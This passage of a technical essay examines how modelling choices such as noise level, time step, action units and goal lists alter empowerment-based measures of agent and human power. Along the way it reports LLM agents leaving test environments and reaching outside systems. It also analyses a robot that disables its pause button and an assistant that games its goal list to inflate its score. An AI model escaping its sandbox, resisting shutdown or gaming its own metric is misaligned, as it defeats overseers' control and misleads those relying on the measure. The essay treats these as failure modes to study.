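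C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

where the maximum covers all ways of dividing the strength limit P into shares Pᵢ. (The 2012 paper prints the gain itself where the squared gain belongs.)

The best division follows a rule called water-filling. A little extra strength in channel i increases capacity in proportion to 1/(1/gᵢ + Pᵢ), so capacity rises most where 1/gᵢ + Pᵢ is smallest. If each channel is a section of a tank with its floor at height 1/gᵢ, strength is like water poured into the tank. It fills the deepest section first and spreads to the next-deepest once it reaches that section's floor.

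For example, if the channels have g = 4 and g = 1, their floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of strength go to the first channel, and any further strength divides equally between the two. With P = 1.25, the first channel gets 1 and the second gets 0.25, for a total of 1.16 + 0.16 = 1.32 bits. Putting everything into the first channel would give 1.29 bits.

Because of this sharing, the strength limit can change which of two states ranks higher. Suppose one state has a single strong channel, with squared gains over noise of 4 and 0, and another has two weaker channels, with values of 2 and 2.

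| Strength limit | One strong channel (4, 0) | Two weaker channels (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | 1.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| P = 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| P = 4 | 2.04 bits | 2.32 bits |

A weak agent does better with the one strong channel. Each extra unit of strength adds less to a channel that already has a lot, so a strong agent benefits more from a second channel. The two states tie at P = 2, where 1 + 4P = (1 + P)².

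The noise level has the same effect, because only the ratio of strength to noise matters. At P = 4, multiplying the noise variance by four gives the same values as P = 1 and puts the single channel ahead again. An arbitrary choice of noise level may therefore determine the ranking.

*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) defines the empowerment of a noiseless agent as the logarithm of the volume of states it can reach, which avoids choosing a noise level. Changing units adds the same constant to every state's value, so the ranking of states stays the same. But this definition always favours states with more channels. In a state with only one channel, the agent can reach only a line of outcomes, which has zero area, so the state's value is minus infinity however strong the channel is.

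Units matter again when Daubt and Redder use the measure to train robots to avoid collisions. They multiply the reward for approaching a target by log(c × volume), where c is a coefficient the user sets. Measuring lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a volume by a million, which affects the reward in the same way as multiplying c by a million. In tests on 100 randomised maps, a simulated drone trained without the volume term succeeded 82% of the time. Drones trained with it succeeded 89% of the time with c = 10, 92% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 0.5. These figures seem to come from one trained drone per setting, so part of the differences may be chance.

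*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also interprets capacity as the volume of reachable final states, but it keeps the noise, adding a small amount to the final state "to ensure finite channel capacity".

### One pendulum, many maps

In the 2012 study, the simulated pendulum starts at rest, hanging down. At each moment the controller calculates where each of several pushes would take the pendulum in half a second, and picks the one that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. The program doesn't reward being upright, but with suitable settings the pendulum still swings back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, then slows down and balances there.

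Salge and colleagues varied the strength limit P and the time step Δt between 0.1 and 1.5. Depending on the combination, the pendulum came to rest at the top, kept swinging, or stayed at the bottom. For every P they tried, it came to rest at the top with at least one Δt. The simulation ran in steps of a hundredth of a second, and they used Δt only to calculate the empowerment map. So when two runs with the same P had different outcomes, the pendulum was the same and only the map differed.

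With a very small Δt, the map depends almost entirely on the angle. The controller may then push straight towards the top and get stuck where gravity balances the motor. With a large Δt, the linear approximation becomes poor, and the map develops fine patterns that seem to mislead the controller.

The map always covers four steps, so a larger Δt also makes the agent look further ahead. Tiomkin and colleagues separate these effects by fixing the period at half a second and dividing it into ever smaller steps. The highest empowerment on the map then approaches a limit, and the step length affects only the numerical accuracy of the result.

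More surprisingly, raising the strength limit P at Δt = 0.7 created a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. Salge and colleagues attribute this to how strength spreads over the two channels, as in the example with gains of (4, 0) and (2, 2). They suspect that the ridge reflects a real change, because it appears at roughly the point where the motor can lift the pendulum without swinging it first. An agent that strong could wait at the bottom and still get anywhere from there.

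The size of the time step casts doubt on this interpretation. The published matrix assumes that angle and speed each change at a constant rate for 0.7 seconds at a time, which is about a third of the natural period of a pendulum one metre long. For that pendulum, the matrix gives squared gains of about 305 and 0.56 at the top, and 197 and 3.3 at the bottom. With unit noise, the bottom overtakes the top near P = 1.2, or near 2.4 if a factor of Δt missing from the printed matrix is restored.

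This assumption distorts the result. As a frictionless pendulum moves, any small patch of starting states on a plot of angle against speed should keep the same area. The approximation instead multiplies that area by 5.8 at each step at the bottom and by 3.8 at the top, which greatly exaggerates the agent's influence at the bottom. If we solve the linearised equations exactly, the top has more capacity than the bottom at every P, whatever the pendulum's length. The exact solution is also flawed, because an upright pendulum soon falls too far for a linear approximation to hold. The simple example proves that a higher strength limit can reverse a ranking, but the study doesn't establish that it does so for a real pendulum.

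### What an engineer could measure

Most of these choices have a correct answer if the agent is a real machine.

| Choice | Fact that can settle it | How it becomes an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measured error of the sensor and motor | The modeller sets the variance to 1 in an arbitrary unit |
| Bins | The smallest difference the sensor reports | The modeller rounds more coarsely than the sensor does |
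| Units | None needed, if the noise is converted too | The unit changes but the number for the noise does not |
| Strength limit | The largest push the motor can deliver | The modeller picks a value that suits the approximation |
| Time step | How often the agent can change its action | The steps are too coarse for the equations of motion |

For example, Daubt and Redder use such a fact when they set the time horizon to the time a robot needs to stop from its maximum speed.

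Even a correctly measured motor doesn't fit the formula exactly. P limits the average squared push, so under the formula an agent can occasionally push much harder than its motor allows if it pushes gently the rest of the time. Salge and colleagues use this limit because it makes the calculation tractable. They suggest fixed bounds, such as an acceleration between −4 and +10 metres per second squared, would suit a robot arm better, but they knew of no direct way to compute capacity with such bounds for several noisy channels.

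A measurable noise level is harder to find when several agents share a world. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent a noise level, a strength limit and a sensor matrix, which selects the parts of its future state that count. All the agents have the same planning horizon. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent's sensor matrix selects only its own angle. The choice of sensor can determine whether the strength limit affects rankings. A single reading gives only one channel, so for a pendulum on its own, changing the strength limit could not reverse any ranking.

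With two pendulums joined by a tendon, the outcome depended on the relative strength of their motors. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the top and held the other back through the tendon. If the motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other reached the top even with a motor too weak to get there alone.

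In this method, each agent's noise includes the other agent's possible pushes as well as its own sensor error. Shah and colleagues assume that each agent spreads its possible pushes to maximise its own capacity, given what the other does. Because the noise depends on the pushes an agent could make rather than those it is making, a strong neighbour that is standing still lowers an agent's measured empowerment as much as one in the same position that is pushing hard. Measuring the actual disturbances would not reveal this noise.

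## A language-model agent: what counts as one action

For a language model that writes text and calls tools, one action could be a token, a tool call or a completed task. The model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A tool call, such as a command to open a file, may take many tokens, and a task may take many calls. The model therefore has no single time step, unlike a motor-driven pendulum, whose time step is determined by how often the motor changes its push.

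*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys research on training language models and describes two conventions for what counts as one action. If the model only writes an answer, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. If it works with tools over many turns, its complete response in a turn is the action. In one set-up that Zhang cites, agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn.

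*CAPO* (2026) justifies the longer unit on the grounds that the environment responds only to a complete action, so nothing outside the model changes while it is still writing. *Turn-PPO* (2025) adds that token-sized steps change the state unevenly, by one token within a response but by a whole block of tool output between responses. Some models mix units. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the coding assistant's action is a piece of text of any length, while the programmer's is to accept or reject it and add one token.

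### From 16.6 bits to 3

Empowerment over one step cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the unit sets a ceiling.

| One action is | Choices | Ceiling per step |
|---|---|---|
| A token | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| A call to a tool | 8 | 3 bits |
| A task from a list | 4 | 2 bits |

Whether the agent reaches the ceiling depends on the sensor. If the sensor reads the text, every token leads to a different reading, so the agent has 16.6 bits in every state. Ofer's chatbot model is similar, because its state records everything written. If the sensor reads only the files on a computer, the agent usually has 0 bits over a single token, because no file changes until the call is complete.

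The 3 bits for a tool call cover only the choice of tool, but many tools also take free text. A tool that saves a 100-token note can leave a file in 100,000¹⁰⁰ different states, which is about 1,660 bits if the sensor reads the file. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives a simpler version of this case, in which an m-bit action sets a variable unrelated to anything else and empowerment over that variable is m bits. Adding a notepad to the tools can therefore outweigh every other difference in the agent's power.

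### What extra actions add

Describing actions more finely doesn't by itself raise empowerment. Suppose each of the eight tools has a two-token name. There are ten billion possible pairs of tokens, so empowerment can be at most 33.2 bits. If every pair that names no tool produces the same error message, the agent has only nine distinguishable outcomes, and its empowerment is 3.17 bits. But if the error message repeats the faulty command, each pair produces a different reading and empowerment rises to 33.2 bits.

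If two actions produce each sensor reading with the same probability, using one in place of the other changes neither H(O) nor H(O|A), so the agent can drop one of them without losing capacity. *Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent that can go left, go right or look at a cue. Before it sees the cue, left and right both lead to an equal chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one action, but after it sees the cue they lead to different states.

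A new action adds to an agent's measured power only to the extent that its effects can be distinguished from those of the other actions. Suppose an agent has two actions, one that always produces sensor reading X and one that always produces Y, and the modeller adds a third.

| The third action produces | Empowerment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 bit | 0 |
| X or Y, with equal chances | 1 bit | 0 |
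| X or a new reading Z, with equal chances | 1.17 bits | 0.17 |
| Z | 1.58 bits | 0.58 |

The agent could imitate the second row by choosing at random between the actions it already has, even though the row is not a duplicate. Anthony and colleagues relied on the same property when they cut thousands of action sequences to a few with distinct outcomes. Listing a button twice therefore doesn't change empowerment, but listing a room twice can, because it gives the sensor an extra reading.

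### What n steps means

Five-step empowerment could cover five tokens, five tool calls or five tasks, depending on what counts as one action. In the software set-up, five tokens are about 1/400 of a turn, too few for most commands. The effect of a discount factor also depends on this choice. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after one turn of 2,000 tokens keeps about two billionths of its value. A discount factor of 0.9 per turn corresponds to about 0.99995 per token.

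Measuring longer actions can reveal control that measuring single steps misses. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint, simulates two versions of an agent on a ring of positions. In one, the effect of moving left or right depends on an alternating phase, so the order of moves matters. Median empowerment for one move is 1.05 bits in both versions. For two moves, it is 1.66 bits where order matters and 1.12 bits where it doesn't. A modeller who treated each pair of moves as one action would find that difference over a single action.

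A task also differs from a fixed sequence of calls because the agent can react to the results of earlier calls. Suppose an agent must log in with one of 1,000 equally likely passwords, and a file contains the right one. If the agent must choose all its calls in advance, its guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and the choice between guessing and doing nothing is worth about 0.0005 bits. If "log in" is one action that includes reading the file, the agent can choose whether to be logged in, which is worth 1 bit.

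Recent work on empowerment has moved towards larger units of action. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses whole skills (policies that respond to what happens) as the channel's input and measures their effects many steps later. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also measures skills and compares its method with four others, three of which measure single actions. For a language-model agent, though, a list of tasks is close to a list of goals, so treating a whole task as one action, the coarsest option, brings back the choice of goals that empowerment was meant to avoid.

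### Bits per step, per second and per joule

Dividing empowerment by step length can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a slow agent has 3 bits of empowerment per step and takes ten seconds for each step, while a fast agent has 1 bit per step and takes one second. The slow agent has more empowerment per step, but the fast one has more per second (1 bit against 0.3). *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes empowerment per joule instead. If each step uses 30 joules for the slow agent and 20 for the fast one, the slow agent ranks higher again, with 0.1 bits per joule against 0.05.

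Dividing by time also assumes that the bits from successive actions add up. If the fast agent sets a different switch every second, it has 10 bits after ten seconds, but if it keeps setting the same switch, only the last setting is visible and it has 1 bit, fewer than the slow agent's 3. The rate also depends on the horizon. On the open grid from the box experiment, empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step, 1.19 bits per step over five steps and 0.78 bits per step over ten.

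Averages over interactions also depend on what counts as an interaction. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent has one bit at some ticks of a display and none at others. The total over an endless run diverges, so the paper uses an average in bits per interaction. Such an average falls if the modeller counts more of the agent's idle moments as interactions.

It is safer to give both agents the same period and sensor, and to compute what each can bring about by the end of that period. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* likewise requires all systems in a comparison to have the same level of detail in their readings, or the same noise model.

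### Estimates for real agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, look for a way to evaluate agents without hand-written goals. They treat whatever the agent submits to its environment in one step as one action, so a click and a typed paragraph each count once. An action can also be a move in a grid puzzle or the Tower of Hanoi, a browser command, or a call to a customer-service tool.

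*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* estimates effective empowerment from an agent's recorded behaviour and does not compute channel capacity. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between one action and a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The later state is k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. The average is nine steps at γ = 0.9, the value the paper uses to calculate the maximum for the Tower of Hanoi.

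Effective empowerment, unlike capacity, depends on what the agent does. At a fork with two doors, an agent that takes the left one nine times in ten scores at most 0.47 bits instead of 1, even if left is the better choice. In the experiments, varied goals keep behaviour from becoming too uniform. These goals are not an input to the estimator, but they affect the score through the agent's choices.

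Text adds another difficulty because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues use a language model to turn each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. They train two scores, one for how well the current text and action together predict a later text, and one for how well the current text alone does. Their estimate is the average difference between the two scores. The embedding therefore determines which differences between texts affect the estimate, as the sensor did for the robot.

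In the two games, the embedding method's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values from direct counting. Song and colleagues then had a language model reword the observations. In the grid puzzle, the direct-counting estimate fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits, presumably because most sentences appeared too rarely to be paired with several actions, while the embedding method gave 0.155. In the Tower of Hanoi, rewording cut the embedding method's mean estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, compared with 0.295 from direct counting. Song and colleagues report a typical error of 0.127 bits for the reworded version of that game, which is hard to reconcile with a mean that is 0.27 bits too low.

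On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, three OpenAI models had an effective empowerment of 0.36 to 0.71 bits per action. GPT-4o scored highest on all four sites. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with task rewards on three of the sites (0.83 to 0.94) across the four models tested, which included the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the number of states visited did worse. The measure seems more useful for comparing models on one site than for comparing results from different sites.

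The set of actions and sensor readings can inflate an agent's empowerment score, as two failures show. In a simulated retail service, smaller models invented invalid tool calls. The error messages repeated the faulty commands, so they varied too, which raised the smaller models' empowerment above that of a larger model. On the Reddit copy in WebArena, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, often for the real Reddit. The outside pages added to the variety of states it reached but didn't help with its tasks.

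Another experiment required the agent to find a username and password and log in, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. The browser splits the login into separate actions, and the difference between valid and invalid entries was statistically significant only for the password. If the browser had a single "log in" command, that action would have received all the credit.

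Song and colleagues also tested three text encoders, which gave typical errors between 0.034 and 0.054 bits in the grid puzzle. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They report no test of other discount rates or units of action, so it is unclear whether changing either would alter their rankings.

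### Choices that were never the agent's

A modeller can also credit an agent with a choice it doesn't have. Tsiokos checks for this with null tests, cases where the correct answer is known to be zero. In one, the world changes but the agent has only one action, and empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. In the other, an outside schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment is then 0 bits if the modeller treats the schedule as part of the world, but 1 bit if the modeller treats it as the agent's action.

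The formula works correctly in both versions of the schedule test, and the error is in the list of actions. Suppose a company's server installs new software every night, and the log records the installations under an AI agent's account. An analyst who takes the agent's actions from the log will conclude that the agent controls the installations. To test the list, the analyst can disconnect the agent, leave everything else running and compute the measure again. Any power that remains comes from something other than the agent.

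Estimates from recorded behaviour can be wrong in this way even if every listed action is the agent's own. Suppose an agent always presses a button marked 1 before walking to a goal in the east, and a button marked 2 before walking to a goal in the west. Neither button does anything, but the choice of button predicts where the agent ends up, so an estimator that isn't given the goal assigns the press up to 1 bit. Song and colleagues have some evidence against a large error of this kind, because in both games invalid moves, which change nothing, scored significantly lower than valid ones.

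Zhang shows that it may be impossible to tell from records alone whether an action helps or harms. Suppose an unrecorded coin toss decides whether a server is in mode A or mode B, and the agent always picks the matching command and succeeds. Command A might work in both modes and command B only in mode B, or command B might work in both modes and command A only in mode A. The records are the same either way, but choosing A over B raises the chance of success by one half in the first case and lowers it by one half in the second. One can find out which case holds by restoring the same starting state and trying each command from it. The restored state must include the server's hidden mode as well as the visible text.

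Null tests only detect power where there should be none, so they can't detect actions missing from the action list. In 2026, there were incidents in which AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems. One was the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which the evaluation organisation METR investigated. These incidents suggest that an agent's real action set can be larger than the intended one.

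## An assistant that measures a person's power

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still try to leave them able to do many different things. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, including one under which a robot must keep the human's empowerment high. Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to their coding assistant, which writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. It continues the programmer's text as long as a language model assigns the whole continuation a high enough probability.

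Heitzig and Potham design their robot to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goal, because human goals change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. The robot instead tends to choose actions that keep people's goal-attainment power high.

To measure a person's power, the robot needs a model of that person. Its designer has to choose the person's states, actions, horizon and goals, and predict how the person would pursue each goal. If a researcher makes these choices badly, the result is misleading. A robot using the same model also acts on that result, and the person affected usually had no part in the choices.

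### What a trajectory reveals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge* connects empowerment and goal-attainment power through goal revelation, which is how much an observer learns about a person's goal by watching the trajectory (the sequence of states that follows). Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and the observer considers each equally likely. The observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Goal revelation is 2 bits if the person always reaches the intended room, and 0 if locked doors keep them in the hall whichever room they want.

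Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passing from actions to states ≤ empowerment

The floor exists because an observer can guess the person's goal from the one the person attained. If people attain their goals 90% of the time, this guess is wrong at most 10% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts that error rate into an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. With four goals and ζ = 1, the trajectory must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. With ζ = 2, this minimum falls to 1.00 bits. The proof assumes that no trajectory attains two goals and that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely.

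The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The states therefore can't contain more information about the goal than about the actions. They may contain less, because someone who acts partly at random also affects the states in ways that have nothing to do with their goal.

Empowerment comes last because it is a maximum over all possible ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole trajectory, not only its final state, and let the person react to what they see. This makes empowerment at least as large as in the original definition.

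### Seven switches or four doors

The inequalities give no guarantee in the other direction, so a person can have high empowerment and still attain nothing. To prove this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an environment in which a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms. The hub has a board of seven on-off switches. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. They want to be in one particular room, and they stay in whichever room they enter. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

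If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step: seven flips and waiting. Trying a door has the same effect as waiting. Every three-step sequence of these actions produces a different trajectory, so there are 8³ = 512. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, which makes 13 trajectories.

| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal | Goal-attainment power |
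|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 | −∞ |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 | 2 bits |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore turns on the switches and leaves the person stuck in the hub. With N rooms, m switches and T steps, empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) for the switches and log₂(NT + 1) for the doors. The switches give more empowerment whenever they outnumber the rooms, and the difference grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits and would not open a door.

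Counting only the final state still ranks the switches above the doors. In three steps the person can leave any pattern with at most three switches on, which gives 64 patterns, or 6 bits. The doors give five final positions, or 2.32 bits. A sensor that reports only the person's location ranks the doors first, with 3.70 bits against 0 for the switches. But a designer who chooses this sensor has already decided that the person cares about rooms and not switches.

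Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think real environments have the same imbalance, because people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle lies. That makes the failure plausible outside the example, though the example can't show how common it is.

### A drinks machine with swapped wires

Goal revelation has a different weakness. Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It serves the drink on the label 90% of the time and otherwise serves nothing. An observer who sees the drink knows exactly what the person wanted, but learns nothing if the machine fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

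Now suppose someone swaps the wires and people keep pressing the button for the drink they want. An observer who knows about the swap can tell from a cup of tea that the person wanted coffee. Goal revelation and empowerment are both still 0.9 bits. But nobody gets the right drink, so goal-attainment power falls from 0.70 bits (with ζ = 2) to minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the same result for any number of goals, provided the original interface never delivered a goal the person wasn't pursuing and the rewiring moves every goal.

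They note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had earlier found a version of this problem in assistive interfaces, where randomly permuting the keys doesn't change how much information commands carry about the next state. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, and rewarded interfaces that drew clearer commands. Goal-attainment power doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a model of what people do after getting the wrong drink. If people in the model quickly learn to press the other button, swapping the buttons reduces their measured power only slightly, even if real users never learn to do so.

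Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor how much power users of a deployed system keep. It uses two averages from interaction logs: how often users attain the goal they were pursuing, and how many goals an interaction attains, intended or not. The logs must record which goal each user was pursuing. With four goals, one attained per interaction and a 90% success rate, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. At 25%, the success rate expected by chance, this lower bound is zero. It rises again to 0.42 bits if no user ever succeeds, because always missing the intended goal is also informative. Anyone using the monitor therefore also has to check whether the success rate is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on the result, because this would corrupt the measurement.

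### How often the measures agree

The two failures come from environments built to produce them. To see what happens in environments that weren't, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random ones with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, and each action can lead to five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

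Average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Average goal revelation was 0.497 bits, of which the floor guaranteed 0.274 bits. In this simulation, the floor ranks states in the same order as goal-attainment power, so it can substitute for that measure.

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and goal-attainment power | 0.62 | 41.8% |
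| Empowerment and goal-attainment power | 0.58 | not reported |

A correlation of 0.75 means that two measures put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order, and 0.58 corresponds to 79%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make it sound by comparing it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly mild, since the state with the most goal-attainment power ranked on average above 96% of the others in goal revelation.

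The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The design also favours agreement between the two measures, because every outcome is a goal someone might have and every button is labelled correctly. Adding useless switches or swapped wires could reduce that agreement to zero.

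### What the axioms settle

The case for goal-attainment power rests partly on the axioms from which Heitzig and Potham derive it. Several of these axioms concern a person's capability to reach a single goal, which must depend only on the probabilities of trajectories, be zero exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, and be computable one step at a time. Several formulas meet these requirements. Heitzig and Potham choose the discounted probability of success because it is the simplest, and they call this a pragmatic choice.

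Other axioms specify how to combine the goals. Neutrality to labels means that the score depends on how capable the person is of attaining each goal, not on what the goals are. Someone who can choose between four hair colours has as much power as someone who can choose between four careers. Indifference to unreachable goals means that adding a goal the person can't attain doesn't change the score. This keeps impossible wishes from distorting the score, but it also means the score doesn't reflect what a person lacks. Someone who can attain four of five listed goals has 2 bits of power, the same as someone who can attain four of 4,000.

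A further axiom requires that goals equally attainable in two states have no effect on which state ranks higher. Together with continuity and the rule that more capability means more power, this axiom implies a sum over goals. The exponent ζ follows from requiring that an equal delay for all goals leave the ranking unchanged. Its suggested value of 2 comes from a symmetry that is neat, but that nothing about power requires. If chance picks one of k equally likely outcomes and the person has no influence, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which at ζ = 2 is the exact negative of the log₂ k bits that full control gives.

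An assistant usually affects more than one person. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the environments. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power I into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality counts. Take two people with 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, their term alone is 1, and P is negative however much power the other gains. With ξ = 2, not even unlimited gains for three others could make up for that loss.

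### What the parameters change

The robot also has to combine power over time and over uncertain futures, which adds more parameters.

| Parameter | What it sets | Expected effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| γ for the person | how much delay reduces a capability | lower values favour goals the person can attain soon |
| ζ | how much reliability counts | higher values favour fewer, more reliable options |
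| ξ | aversion to inequality between people | higher values protect the least powerful more |
| γ for the robot | weight of people's future power | lower values favour power in the near term |
| η | aversion to inequality over time | higher values keep power steadier |
| ρ | aversion to uncertainty | higher values make the robot reduce uncertainty |
| β for the robot | how strictly it maximises | lower values limit the damage from errors in the measure |

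Most of these effects come from the formulas or from toy models. In one such model, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β here measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 3, this gives about 19 options with ζ = 2 and about 10 with ζ = 3. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But a person with 19 options would pick the one they want only 53% of the time, which seems a poor result for a measure meant to reward reliability.

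In another example, a person orders A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. In the 2026 paper, the robot asks once when γ = 0.99 for the person. Heitzig and Potham reported in 2025 that it would ask twice with the same numbers. The results differ only because one calculation counts the steps of the final, successful round as delay and the other does not.

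The 2025 version also includes a learning experiment in a small grid world. A locked door kept a person from the square they wanted to reach, and the robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment used one set of parameters, so it doesn't test the effects in the table. It also counted every open square as a possible goal. If it had counted only squares on the person's side of the door, unlocking the door would not have increased their measured power.

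### Who writes the list of goals

The axioms apply to any goal family, so the robot's choice can depend on which goals the designer lists. In the switchboard example, suppose the designer adds the board's 128 possible final patterns to the four rooms. With the switches on, the person can attain 64 of these goals, which gives 6 bits. With the doors working, they can attain the four rooms and the blank pattern, which gives 2.32 bits. A robot maximising goal-attainment power now chooses the switches, as a robot maximising empowerment does. That may be the right choice for someone who enjoys making patterns.

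Broad goals cause a different distortion. Under the 2026 axioms, goals can overlap, and any goal that the current state satisfies counts as fully attained. A prisoner who can do nothing, but whose goals include being indoors, being dry and being in the city, therefore has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of power. The 2025 version avoided this by recommending that every trajectory attain exactly one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid it by excluding overlapping goals and goals already attained at the start.

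Near-duplicates matter most when the robot's own operation is at stake. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its pause button. A working button gives the person 1 extra bit, but the person loses the robot's help, worth d bits, while the robot is paused. Let p be the chance that the robot is paused at any step and γ its discount rate. With ξη = 1, their definitions imply that it leaves the button working if

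p < 1/(γ(2^d − 1))

Suppose the person can attain four goals alone and four more with the robot's help, so d = log₂(8/4) = 1. With γ = 0.99, the robot leaves the button working for every p. If the designer lists each of the four assisted goals in seven variants that differ in nothing the person cares about, the person can attain 32 goals with help, so d = 3 and the limit on p falls to 0.14. A robot that expects to be paused one step in five now disables the button. The variants change the robot's decision, as the extra game-over screens did in Pac-Man.

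For help worth 10 bits, the paper's own definitions put the limit at about one step in a thousand. They give a state in which the person has I bits of power a penalty of 2^(−ξηI). The published proof uses I^(−ξη) instead, which gives a more reassuring limit of about one step in eleven.

A robot cannot change a fixed list of goals, but designers may not write the list by hand. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without data about a particular person. If the developers later update the list from the robot's interactions, the robot can influence it. For example, an assistant that keeps offering twelve kinds of coffee could cause twelve easily satisfied coffee goals to be added to the list, which would raise its score for the same service. It would be even easier for the assistant to promote goals that are met whatever it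 does.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can be distorted or manipulated, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They warn of "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They make the robot maximise less strictly as a general protection against errors in the measure, but this only weakens an incentive to game the list.

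Their more specific answer is to drop the separate list of goals and count every state as a goal, or every possible continuation of the trajectory if different routes lead to the same state. Nobody can then add goals without changing the model of the world. But if we apply this rule to the switchboard and ignore discounting, the switches allow 585 continuations (9.19 bits) and the doors 16 (4 bits), so the robot leaves the person in the hub again. The rule also moves the problem of duplicates from the list of goals to the list of states, as Heitzig and Potham themselves warned in 2025 when they rejected single-state goals.

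They also mention replacing the plain sum over goals with one weighted by changing beliefs about what the person wants. This could fix the pause-button problem. If the seven variants of each goal together get the weight of a single goal, d returns to 1 bit and the robot leaves the button alone. But someone has to recognise the variants as variants, and a robot that learns the weights from behaviour is again guessing what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues concede that a robot maximising goal-attainment power can game the choice of its goal family, and leave the problem and a proposed repair to a companion manuscript.

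## What stays the same when the description changes

In each of the seven cases, changing the model changed the measured power. But some changes of description provably don't affect it, and others can change it in only one direction.

### New names

Suppose a modeller renumbers the robot's buttons and translates the names of the rooms into French. Mutual information is a sum with one term for each pair of an action sequence a and a sensor reading o:

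I(A;O) = Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a)/p(o)]

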